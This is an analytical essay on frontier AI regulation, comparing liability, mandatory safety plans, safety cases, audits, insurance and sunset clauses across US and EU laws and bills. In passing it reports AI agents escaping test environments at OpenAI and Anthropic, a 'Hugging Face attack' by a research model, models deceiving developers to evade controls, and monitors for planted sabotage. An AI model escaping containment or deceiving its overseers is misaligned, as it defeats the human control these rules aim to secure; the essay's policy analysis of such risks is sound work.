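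Appeals courts can entrench a technique more firmly by making it part of the law. In 1927 the US Supreme Court held that a driver who couldn't tell whether a train was dangerously close had to stop and get out to look. Seven years later, in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway*, the Court stopped treating this precaution as a general requirement. It recognised that getting out could be useless or even dangerous, because a train might arrive while the driver was walking back to the vehicle.

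Seven years is less time than NHTSA took with headlamps, but it is a long time in AI. A court also can't correct itself until somebody brings a suitable case, and AI companies tend to settle. To avoid this problem, an appeals court could hold only that a particular developer had monitored its agents too little, leaving the next developer free to show that another method works better.

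## Duties to plan, test and justify instead of fixed methods or results

A court may let a developer show that another method works, but the developer usually has to do so only after something has gone wrong. Management-based regulation requires the developer to explain in advance, in its own plan for controlling its risks, why its method works.

Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help somebody make a biological weapon. It works out how this might happen, for example if the model helps a user with some training get past a laboratory step where they are stuck. It then writes a plan that says how it will test for this, what result would worry it and which safeguards it would add. It follows the plan, records the results and lets an auditor examine them. If somebody later finds a jailbreak, it revises the plan and starts again. Coglianese and Crum call this a "plan-do-check-act"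 process.

The law requires these steps but doesn't specify which tests to run, which results should cause concern or which safeguards to use. A regulator can therefore write the law without knowing which filter works best or how to measure the chance of an attack, but it does need to be able to recognise a bad plan.

### Why AI's variety favours planning

Coglianese and Crum argue for this approach mainly because AI is varied. They compare a general-purpose model to a Swiss army knife, because people use the same model to write recipes, check contracts and summarise medical notes. The problems vary with the uses. An experienced lawyer will probably notice a court case that the model invented, but the same error could ruin the appeal of a prisoner who has no lawyer.

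Models also differ in design and training. Small changes to the data or hardware can alter a model's behaviour, and engineers may be unable to produce exactly the same model twice. A regulator that wanted to prescribe a safe design would have to predict the behaviour of many different models in uses that surprise even their developers.

Performance standards handle variety better, but only for a use that somebody has defined. Coglianese and Crum imagine a restaurant that uses a model to pass orders to the kitchen. A regulator could set a standard for how accurately the model passes them on. If the restaurant then lets the model answer questions about allergies, a mistake could kill a customer, and the standard for orders doesn't cover those answers.

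Liability would apply only after harm had occurred. Coglianese and Crum conclude that planning duties are the most realistic way to prevent harm, because a developer can watch how people use its model and change its precautions. They don't rule out fixed rules for well-understood problems. In their article on leashes, for example, they suggest that a regulation might require chatbots to mention a crisis hotline when a user asks for help with self-harm.

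Coglianese and Crum also give an example of what outside review of a plan might catch. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona at night. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't identify her as a person. They think a reviewer might have told the company to test the car more at night. This is plausible, but the person meant to supervise the car was allegedly watching television, which more night-time testing wouldn't necessarily have fixed.

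The argument from variety is more convincing for AI in general than for frontier AI laws, which mostly address a short list of disasters such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A regulator can write that list. For these risks, the better argument is that developers know more about their own models than officials do, and that safety methods change every few months. But developers' knowledge helps the public only if they use it, and Coglianese and Crum make the point conditional on firms having "the right incentives".

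### What the enacted laws fix

Most enacted frontier AI law is management-based. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state laws in California, New York and Illinois all require large developers to have a safety framework, publish reports about their models and report safety incidents. The EU AI Act imposes similar duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones.

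| Law | What it fixes | What it leaves to the developer | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The topics a published framework must cover; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Risk thresholds, tests and safeguards | None required |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar topics; incident reports within 72 hours | Risk thresholds, tests and safeguards | None required, but a new state office will oversee developers |
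| Illinois's SB 315 | A similar framework and incident reports | Risk thresholds, tests and safeguards | Annual audit of compliance from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Duties to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | Most of the choice of tests and safeguards | The European Commission can investigate and evaluate the model |

California's SB 53, for example, requires a large developer to have a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which safeguards it uses, how it protects the model's weights and how it manages risks from using the model internally. The developer must review the framework every year and publish its reasons for any important change within 30 days of making it. California leaves the developer to decide how dangerous a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards, and what those safeguards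 should be. A developer can owe up to $1 million for a violation, including failure to follow its own framework.

In *United States*, Tam describes the Illinois audits as a further step. An auditor will check every year whether a developer follows its own framework.

The EU goes further than the three state laws. It requires developers' evaluations to reflect the state of the art and include attempts to make the model misbehave, so a developer can't satisfy the law with an outdated test. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict or withdraw a model, while the state laws rely mainly on publicity and penalties.

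A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, spells out some of the European duties. Developers that sign it agree to examine four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They define measurable levels of risk, decide which levels are acceptable and justify the decision. Before releasing a model, they send the Commission's AI Office a report, and they often have to bring in outside evaluators. Meta refused to sign. Like the code on marking AI content, this code is one way to comply with the Act, and companies can choose another.

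The definition of an incident can matter as much as anything in the framework. Under SB 53, a loss of control is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face attack apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it under this law only if it met another part of the definition. One part covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, when this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

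### The bills before Congress

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) removes this limit by counting any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but the Hugging Face attack would very probably qualify.

The bill's duties grow with the size of the developer. Every company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report when it releases the model. A large developer, defined as one that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million, would also have to publish a framework and undergo an annual audit of whether it was following that framework. A very large developer, defined as one that has spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion, would have to hire an "independent verification organization",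 licensed by the Department of Commerce, to judge whether its framework and safeguards were good enough.

The developer would still choose the thresholds at which it considered a model dangerous, but a new official in the department would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. State laws such as SB 53 list the topics that a framework must cover, whereas the bill would let an agency decide what a framework must contain on each topic to be acceptable.

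In return, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the same areas. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. This would be a bad trade for the states if the federal requirements were weak.

Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, has since begun to rework it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting, and require disclosures and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hasn't agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him. The original bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July, and Obernolte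 told Saxena that he hoped for a hearing in November (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

Three other members, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. Maloy says it would also bring in outsiders to check developers' work. States could adopt stronger rules. The sponsors are still asking experts for advice on the text, so it isn't yet clear how much the law would specify and how much it would leave to developers.

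Both proposals have the same basic design as the state laws. The main disagreements are about who checks the plan, what the government can do about a bad one and whether states may require more.

### Whether mandatory planning reduces harm

No frontier AI law has been in force long enough to measure its effects. The best evidence comes from American laws on toxic chemicals. In 2007 the economist Lori Bennear studied 14 states, including Massachusetts, that had required factories to plan how to reduce toxic pollution. She compared changes in the releases those states' factories reported to the federal government with changes in states without a planning law.

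Factories that had to plan reduced their releases by about 30% more than factories that didn't. This is a large effect for a duty to write a plan, especially since some of the laws didn't require factories to carry out their plans. But the difference lasted only about six years after a state adopted its law. Factories may have found the easy improvements first, or their managers may have stopped taking planning seriously.

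The true effect may also have been smaller than 30%. Factories had to report a chemical only if they used more than a certain amount, so a factory whose use fell slightly below this amount could appear to have stopped polluting. In a later paper, Bennear estimated that this could explain up to 40% of the fall in reported releases in Massachusetts.

Coglianese and Crum cite her 2007 study as evidence that planning duties can work, along with research that found fewer foodborne illnesses after food companies had to plan for contamination. They also recommend audits and regular updates to keep companies' efforts from fading. If an AI law's effect faded at the same rate, a 2026 law would do little by 2032, when models could be far more dangerous.

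A more basic reason for caution in applying these results to AI is that planning may not reveal savings. A factory that uses less of a toxic chemical buys less of it, so a plan can reveal savings that managers had missed. An AI developer that studies its risks may well find that it should delay a release or spend more on computing power. The developer would learn what to do from planning, but doing it would be no more profitable than before.

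### Weak plans that a developer follows perfectly

The main objection to planning duties is that a developer can write a weak plan and follow it perfectly. Suppose one developer promises to test a filter 3,000 times but runs only 2,500 tests, while another promises 100 and runs them all. If no test fails, the first can claim a failure rate below about 0.12%, and the second only one below about 3%. Yet only the first has broken its plan. A law that punishes developers only for breaking their plans therefore encourages them to promise less.

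Many advocates consider this unacceptable. In a September letter to Senate leaders (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), groups including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute demand that the government set binding safety standards because technology companies "cannot be allowed to set their own rules". California's governor seems to agree. On 18 November he released recommendations for the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

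A legislature can respond by setting minimum content for plans, such as at least 3,000 tests of any filter that protects against biological weapons. This would deal with the second developer, but somebody has to choose the number, and a minimum can go out of date like any other fixed rule. An agency that can revise the minimum every year, as under the FRONTIER Act, should do better. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who describes this rulemaking power as very strong in the FRONTIER Act and "almost nonexistent" in Anthropic's draft bill. Bullock adds that weakening the power could make sense if a president might abuse it against a particular company.

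Outside audits can also help, depending on what the auditor has to decide. An Illinois auditor checks compliance, so it would criticise the developer that ran 2,500 tests and approve the one that ran 100. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would have to judge adequacy, which is the right question, but the bill defines it strangely. Under the bill, a developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each.

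Suppose a model would bring benefits of $100 billion but has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $50 billion, less than the benefits, so the developer's precautions would be acceptable under the bill's definition. They would be acceptable even if the developer had left out a $1 billion safeguard that would cut the chance to 1% and save $40 billion in expected losses. The department could close this gap through its minimum requirements, but it would be simpler for Congress to fix the definition.

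Auditors also have a reason to please whoever pays them. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment, published in 2013, in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally hired their own pollution auditors. Auditors hired this way reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when the true figure was 59%. The researchers assigned auditors to other plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

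Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would choose its own licensed verifier, though the bill requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This is a good incentive, but the Gujarat results suggest that assigning verifiers at random would be even better.

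A verifier also needs a way to tell whether safeguards are good enough. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that somebody has to develop the evaluation methods before auditors can use them. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* accepts that adequate tests don't exist and gives this as a reason to license private verifiers. It argues that the strongest independent work comes from a few small organisations that depend on whatever access developers allow them, and that licensing would attract money and talent to the field.

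That could well happen over several years. In the meantime, the department could license a verifier only if it found the verifier's methods adequate to ensure that models were acceptably safe. It might license nobody if it applied this test strictly, but a licence granted under a looser test would suggest more confidence than the science supports.

The government also needs the power to make a developer correct a bad plan. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders apply only to imminent catastrophic risks, and a provisional order would expire after 45 days. For less urgent problems, verifiers would need a procedure for prescribing corrections. A regulator could do more to prevent harm if it could send back an inadequate plan before the developer acted on it. Coglianese and Crum suggest requiring a regulator's approval when a type of system has already caused problems, such as leaking sensitive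 information.

### Safety cases

Approval works best when the developer has to persuade a reviewer that the system is safe, which is the idea behind a safety case. A reviewer who isn't convinced by the developer's argument and evidence can refuse permission without having to prove that the system is dangerous.

British offshore oil companies have worked under this arrangement since the 1990s. On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked and exploded, and 167 people died. The platform had a permit system meant to alert workers to such maintenance, but staff didn't follow it properly.

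Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, concluded in 1990 that operators should have to show that they had identified and controlled the major hazards on each platform. Regulations in 1992 made it illegal to operate a platform without a safety case that the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, had accepted. Britain hasn't had another platform disaster on that scale. Safety cases probably helped, but companies also installed better equipment, such as valves that isolate a platform from its gas pipelines.

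A safety case starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones. A developer might claim that its model won't help anyone make a biological weapon because it lacks the necessary knowledge, a filter blocks dangerous questions and staff will notice repeated attempts. The developer must then give evidence for each claim and explain why the three together are enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise one proposed case for AI because it uses test results to directly support a claim that a model poses no new risk of cyberattacks, without an argument connecting the results to the claim.

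Long arguments can look more reliable than they are. If a case depends on five independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 0.95⁵, or about 77%. A reviewer therefore has to ask whether each claim seems reasonable and what would happen if one failed.

British safety law also sets a stricter test than the FRONTIER Act. A company has to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", and can leave out a precaution only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The developer that could prevent $40 billion in expected losses with a $1 billion safeguard would therefore have to install it, even if the model was already beneficial overall. The test is harder to apply to extinction. Feakins and colleagues note that even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe would seem to involve unlimited harm, in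 which case almost no precaution would be disproportionate.

Safety cases can also fail badly. In September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The safety case BAE Systems had completed for the aircraft the year before should have identified this danger.

In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. When BAE handed the work over, about 40% of the hazards were still marked "open" and another 30% "unclassified". The independent adviser, QinetiQ, approved it without properly reading the reports.

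Neither a detailed safety case nor an outside reviewer guarantees that anybody has looked hard for danger. AI developers could easily repeat the Nimrod mistake by treating the absence of a catastrophe so far as evidence that their models are safe. Haddon-Cave suggested replacing safety cases with "risk cases", so that people would start by asking what could go wrong. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea.

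Feakins and colleagues think that a good safety case avoids becoming "paper safety" by covering a system from its design until it goes out of use. They criticise AI researchers for concentrating on release. Engineers judge an aircraft's safety by the decisions they made while designing and building it, as well as by whether it crashed during tests. An AI safety case should similarly cover what a developer put in the training data and whether it chose an architecture that made the model's reasoning harder to read.

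The Hugging Face attack supports this criticism. It mostly involved a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a safety case due only at release would not have covered it. If the safety case had begun before training, OpenAI would have had to explain how it would contain the model during evaluations, and a reviewer could have asked which monitors would be running.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their frameworks, but a developer that reviews its own case can accept its own assumptions. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Feakins and colleagues cite, worries that writing a safety case can distort a developer's thinking, and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. Someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for reasons it isn't. A hostile reviewer would help, particularly one with access to the developer's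 records similar to an employee's.

The reviewer would still need a basis for approving a safety case. A car company can point to an industry standard that specifies how rigorously it must control each kind of hazard, and its reviewer can check the evidence against that standard. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no equivalent. An AI regulator could confidently reject a safety case that did not cover internal testing, but would find it much harder to decide whether a thorough one showed that a model was safe.

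## Turning general duties into specific rules as practice matures

A regulator that reads several developers' safety cases every year should gradually get better at judging them. It will see which precautions keep failing and which have been adopted by all careful developers, and it can turn the widely adopted ones into rules. Schuett and colleagues want frontier AI regulation to develop roughly this way. Developers would first have to meet broad principles, such as reducing risks "to an acceptable level". Requirements would become more specific as good practice emerged and the regulator hired people who understood it.

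The proposal depends on close oversight in the meantime. The regulator would need access to developers' information and the power to correct bad practices, and some of its staff might work permanently in developers' offices. Outside organisations would test models and check whether developers followed their own policies. California's SB 53 follows only part of this advice, since it requires no outside check.

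Rules can also become less specific over time. American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements and moved towards principles from the 1990s. By then the requirements had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident, and the industry found them too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues point out that those regulators initially knew more than the companies, because the military had developed the technology. AI regulators start out knowing less than the companies they regulate.

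### When a duty is ready to become a rule

Schuett and colleagues decide the maximum specificity of a requirement by asking how well people understand the risk, whether it is clear what behaviour would reduce it, how important legal certainty is, and how closely firms' interests match the public's. A regulator that can't answer the first two questions will struggle to write a good rule, even if firms want a clear one.

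The last question is hard to apply because a firm whose interests conflict with the public's may exploit a vague principle, but it may also look for loopholes in a precise rule. Schuett and colleagues leave open which danger is greater for frontier AI.

The table applies the questions to three practices.

| Question | Protecting model weights | Testing for dangerous capabilities | Assuring a model's aims |
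|---|---|---|---|
| Do people understand the risk? | Mostly, though some attacks are specific to AI | In part | Poorly |
| Is it clear what would reduce it? | Often, from ordinary computer security | Testing helps, but the best method varies by model | No |
| Does legal certainty matter? | Yes, because controls take time to build | Yes, because a release may depend on the result | Yes, but a regulator can't yet offer much |
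| Do developers' interests match the public's? | Largely, because theft also hurts the developer | Less, because a bad result can delay a release | In part |
| What the law could require now | Some specific controls | Tests for named dangers, with the method left open | Records, research and access for outsiders |

Schuett and colleagues put security in the middle of the range between principles and rules. Good controls depend on the details of each company's systems, but national security experts have long protected secrets from foreign spies. In 2024, RAND researchers used similar expertise to list 38 ways to steal a developer's model weights, and proposed five levels of protection. A rule could already require two people to approve any copying of the weights while leaving the choice of encryption software to the developer.

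They would keep testing requirements much more general, even in voluntary standards. A tester has to draw out everything a model can do by giving it tools, trying different prompts and sometimes training it further. The best way to do this differs between models, and the developer's staff usually know it best. A law could still name the kinds of capability to test for, involve independent testers and make the results count in release decisions. The EU AI Act and its code of practice already come close to this, which seems about as far as a legislature can sensibly go at present.

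None of the nine practices that Schuett and colleagues assess deals specifically with assuring that a model has good aims. The closest is research on AI risks, where they find some agreement about promising directions but little about which matter most or how to pursue them. They think rules could be more specific about giving outside researchers access to models. A regulator could therefore require developers to give this access and to keep training records for the researchers to study, even if it doesn't know what would prove that a model has good aims.

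Even when most developers have adopted a practice, it may not be ready to become a rule. A regulator should also check whether outsiders have confirmed the benefit and whether the practice still works on the next generation of models. Several leading developers supported monitoring models' written reasoning in 2025, but a year later the practice would have done badly on the second test.

### Who could write and revise the details

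A legislature rarely has the expertise to write technical rules or the time to revise them. Schuett and colleagues would assign this work based on who has the knowledge, who can update a requirement quickly, whose interests match the law's purpose, and whether a higher authority can supervise whoever does it.

An agency can gather the most evidence if the legislature lets it demand documents, inspect offices and collect incident reports from every developer. It doesn't earn more from a lax rule, but its officials may come to see problems as the companies do, or hope to work for them later. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, worries at least as much about lobbying by others, such as lawyers, doctors and teachers, who may lose work to AI. A single powerful regulator would give them one place to demand restrictions that protect their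 incomes.

The larger problem is that rules take a long time to make. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 16 rules it examined had taken about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. An agency usually has to follow the same procedure to remove a requirement. Congress can shorten the procedure, as it has for export controls by exempting them from the usual public comment process. That exemption helped the Commerce Department close the gap in its chip rules within about a year of Nvidia's first modified chip.

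But a quick procedure helps little if the agency using it lacks money. Ball notes that the bureau enforcing those chip controls is underfunded and relies on outdated computer systems, although both parties have often supported its work.

A standards body can draw on engineers from across an industry, and a statute can refer to the standard they write. But the engineers' evidence comes mainly from their employers, which may not want to show a committee of rivals how their safeguards failed. Those employers also save money if the standard is lax.

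Standards bodies aren't necessarily faster than agencies. The International Organization for Standardization estimates that a new standard usually takes about three years. In 2023 the European Commission asked two European bodies to write standards for the AI Act by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. The code of practice for general-purpose models took about ten months from its first meeting to publication. The Commission appointed independent experts to draft it, and they consulted hundreds of participants but didn't need them all to agree.

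How an outdated standard loses its legal force depends on how the law refers to it. American federal regulations can adopt only a particular edition, so that edition remains law until the agency amends its rule, even if engineers replaced it years ago. In the EU, authorities presume that a company complies with the law if it follows an official standard, though it can also comply in another way. Schuett and colleagues suggest that regulators keep the power to decide whether a standard carries this "presumption of conformity", so that they could withdraw it from a bad standard without waiting for the committee that wrote it.

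### Private bodies that compete

Ball questions whether a single authority should write the rules. Under his proposal, the government would license several private bodies, each with its own technical standards and ways of checking compliance. A developer could choose to submit to the oversight of one of these bodies, and in return would be protected from tort claims over harm that customers caused by misusing its models.

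Ball compares AI to the telephone network. If a criminal uses a phone to defraud thousands of people, the victims can't sue the phone company. He also considers lawsuits a wasteful way to compensate victims, who by most estimates get only about half of what defendants pay. He contrasts this with an American scheme for vaccine injuries, in which victims receive about 85%.

Ball thinks a developer should probably be liable if its model escapes during a test and defrauds strangers. On that reasoning, his plan would not have protected OpenAI from liability after the Hugging Face attack.

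A private body could examine the internal practices of several developers and share lessons among them, which the developers may hesitate to do directly for fear of breaking antitrust law. It would also have a reason to drop an outdated requirement, because developers could switch to a competing body with a better one. But developers could just as easily switch to a body with a weaker requirement, so a body may gain customers by being lax. Ball includes safeguards against this "race to the bottom", but their effect would depend heavily on how strictly the government enforced them.

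In Europe, medical device manufacturers choose and pay a private organisation to certify their products, and these certifiers can miss fraud. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while a German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality system. TÜV inspected the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never examined its business records. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. An AI certifier would need to make surprise visits and search records itself, but a developer allowed to choose its certifier might prefer one that did neither.

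California's SB 813 began as something close to Ball's idea. Fathom, an organisation where he was a fellow, sponsored the bill (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 813*, 2026). The March 2025 version offered civil immunity for harm caused by certified AI (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). By May, the bill instead required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless proven otherwise (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025).

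The law that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 offers much less. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from AI. Developers don't have to hire an auditor. The state's Government Operations Agency must decide by 1 January 2028 how it will designate "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. Developers may pay these organisations, but the payment can't depend on the result.

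This removes most of the danger of granting immunity based on a weak certifier's approval, but it also removes most of a developer's reason to take part. Careless developers can stay out, although careful ones might still want a good audit to show a jury or a customer.

SB 813 could be more useful for learning which practices have matured. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so the state doesn't have to choose one approach in advance. Designated organisations must summarise their methods every year for the agency and the Legislature. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report their findings to the Legislature. If four organisations with different approaches came to require the same control, legislators would have a reasonable basis for making it compulsory. An earlier draft went further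 by having a state commission write both minimum and advanced standards, according to the California Assembly.

A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 2029, they must join a public register before selling or conducting audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must follow widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist, state what they couldn't check and, where appropriate, suggest a remedy for each deficiency. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules from the register, after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem.

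Those audit reports would be excellent evidence about which safeguards tend to fail, but the law doesn't require the auditor to give them to anyone except the company it audited. The Legislature also weakened the limits on auditors taking jobs with companies they audit. An earlier version of the bill barred them from doing so for 12 months after the audit, but the final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit.

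California has begun to build an auditing profession before requiring frontier developers to use it. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit", with more requirements to follow.

### Insurers as authors of requirements

Insurers can set requirements without a licence from the government, by charging developers less if they adopt a safeguard or refusing to cover those that don't. When claims from ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) rose sharply around 2020, many insurers stopped covering companies that lacked multi-factor login. Insurers can drop a requirement when a policy comes up for renewal, typically after a year, which is much faster than amending a regulation.

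An insurer pays for accidents, so its interests are closer to the public's than those of a certifier that only collects fees. But it pays only up to the policy's limit. Suppose it covers the first $100 million of a possible $1 billion accident, and a safeguard would cut the yearly chance of that accident from 2% to 1%. The safeguard would save society an average of $10 million a year, but the insurer only $1 million. If the safeguard costs $4 million, a rival insurer that doesn't require it could charge $1 million more and still win the customer.

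Insurers learn mainly from claims. They had thousands of ransomware claims to study, but they have few from frontier AI and none from an AI catastrophe. They may respond by refusing cover instead of working out which safeguards to require. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies.

Something similar happened in the 1980s. Ball describes how makers of vaccines and aircraft, among many others, couldn't afford insurance or couldn't get it at all because insurers found the liability system too unpredictable. When insurers refuse coverage for this reason, every firm in the industry comes under pressure, including the careful ones, and none of them learns what to improve.

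### Sunset dates, reviews and equivalent methods

A legislature can reduce the risk of lock-in by giving a rule an expiry date, called a sunset. The rule then lapses unless its supporters win a new vote to keep it, so opponents no longer have to win a vote to remove it.

A sunset clause can let a good rule lapse by accident. In July 2023 the American government lost its power to enforce security rules at more than 3,000 high-risk chemical facilities. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but a senator objected to a quick vote and the law expired. A sunset is safer if it applies only to the required method. For example, a law could permanently require developers to detect agents that act without permission, but require a particular type of monitor for only two years. If the legislature forgot to renew the monitor requirement, developers would still have to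 detect such agents.

A review is less drastic, because the rule stays in force during it. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must review its main air quality standards every five years. The EPA has often missed this deadline, and campaigners have sued to make it act. SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to review its criteria "regularly" and revise them as technology and best practices change. This lets the agency respond quickly, but without a deadline it will be hard to prove that a review is overdue.

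Events such as a serious incident or a drop in a safeguard's performance can also trigger a review. Drafters need to set the consequences carefully. If a law required developers to monitor a model's written reasoning, but lifted the duty if monitors caught less than 80% of planted sabotage in tests, a developer could escape the duty by building a model whose reasoning is harder to read. A better rule would start a review after a failed test and require the developer to add another safeguard in the meantime.

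An equivalence clause lets a firm replace a required method with another if it proves that the replacement works as well. American employers can apply for a permanent exemption from a workplace safety standard by showing that their own method would keep workers equally safe. In 2022 the payment card industry added a similar option to its rules, which lets a company design its own control if it explains how the control meets the stated objective and an assessor tests it. Businesses that assess themselves can't use this option, so it mostly helps companies that can afford an outside assessor.

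Frontier developers can afford to prove that an alternative method is equivalent, but they need something to measure. If a required filter blocks 99% of known harmful requests, a developer can run its alternative on the same requests and compare the results. But if a law requires a training method meant to give models good aims, nobody knows how well that method works, so no developer can show that another is equally good. Equivalence clauses therefore help least where a rule is most likely to be mistaken. SB 813 has a narrower clause that lets audits prepared for substantially similar requirements count if they also meet California's. This avoids duplicated work but doesn't affect which safety methods a developer may use.

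### Stalling and waiting too long

If specific rules arrive only when practice has matured, developers that dislike rules have a reason to keep practice looking immature. They could publish little, use different terms for the same safeguard, or tell legislators that the question needs more research. Some would honestly believe that more research was needed, and a regulator with less expertise would struggle to tell which. According to the California Assembly, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, wrote when AB 1405 was before the Assembly that the industry was still developing and that audits were costly. Both points are fair, but a company could make them in almost any year.

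In 1984, Congress banned companies from disposing of untreated hazardous waste on land. The ban would take effect in stages, on a series of dates, unless the Environmental Protection Agency had set treatment standards by then. This gave companies that depended on landfills a reason to want the standards finished rather than delayed, and the agency completed the last major group in May 1990.

An AI law could do the same for tests of hacking ability by requiring developers, from a set date, to run them without an internet connection unless the regulator had approved a less restrictive method. Developers that found this inconvenient would have a good reason to share evidence that less restrictive methods work. The approach needs a strict default that is safe and that developers can tolerate. For assuring a model's aims, the only obvious default is a ban on release, which reopens the argument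 over licensing.

Other critics would say that waiting for practice to mature is far too slow. California's rules for designating verification organisations are due in 2028 and its register of auditors in 2029. Ball expects any expensive AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year. At that rate, it would be 10,000 times cheaper by the end of an average federal rulemaking, which takes four years. Four years is a long time to extend such a trend, but Epoch AI's slower estimate, that the computation needed for a given capability halves every eight months, would still reduce it to a sixty-fourth over the same period.

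Schuett and colleagues would apply the general duty from the first day, so a regulator could order one developer to fix a dangerous practice without first writing a rule for everyone. This works only if the regulator already has the staff and powers that they recommend building up urgently.

A regulator could also issue narrow, temporary rules after an incident, without waiting for a mature science of AI safety. Once it was clear that agents had escaped from tests at both OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, it could have given every developer two weeks to check its test environments for routes to the internet.

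Aviation regulators routinely turn general duties into specific rules, but they can act quickly and still choose the wrong remedy. Nine days after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash in October 2018, the Federal Aviation Administration issued an emergency order telling airlines to add instructions to the flight manual. The order still relied on pilots to recognise the problem and correct it in time, and a second 737 MAX crashed four months later.
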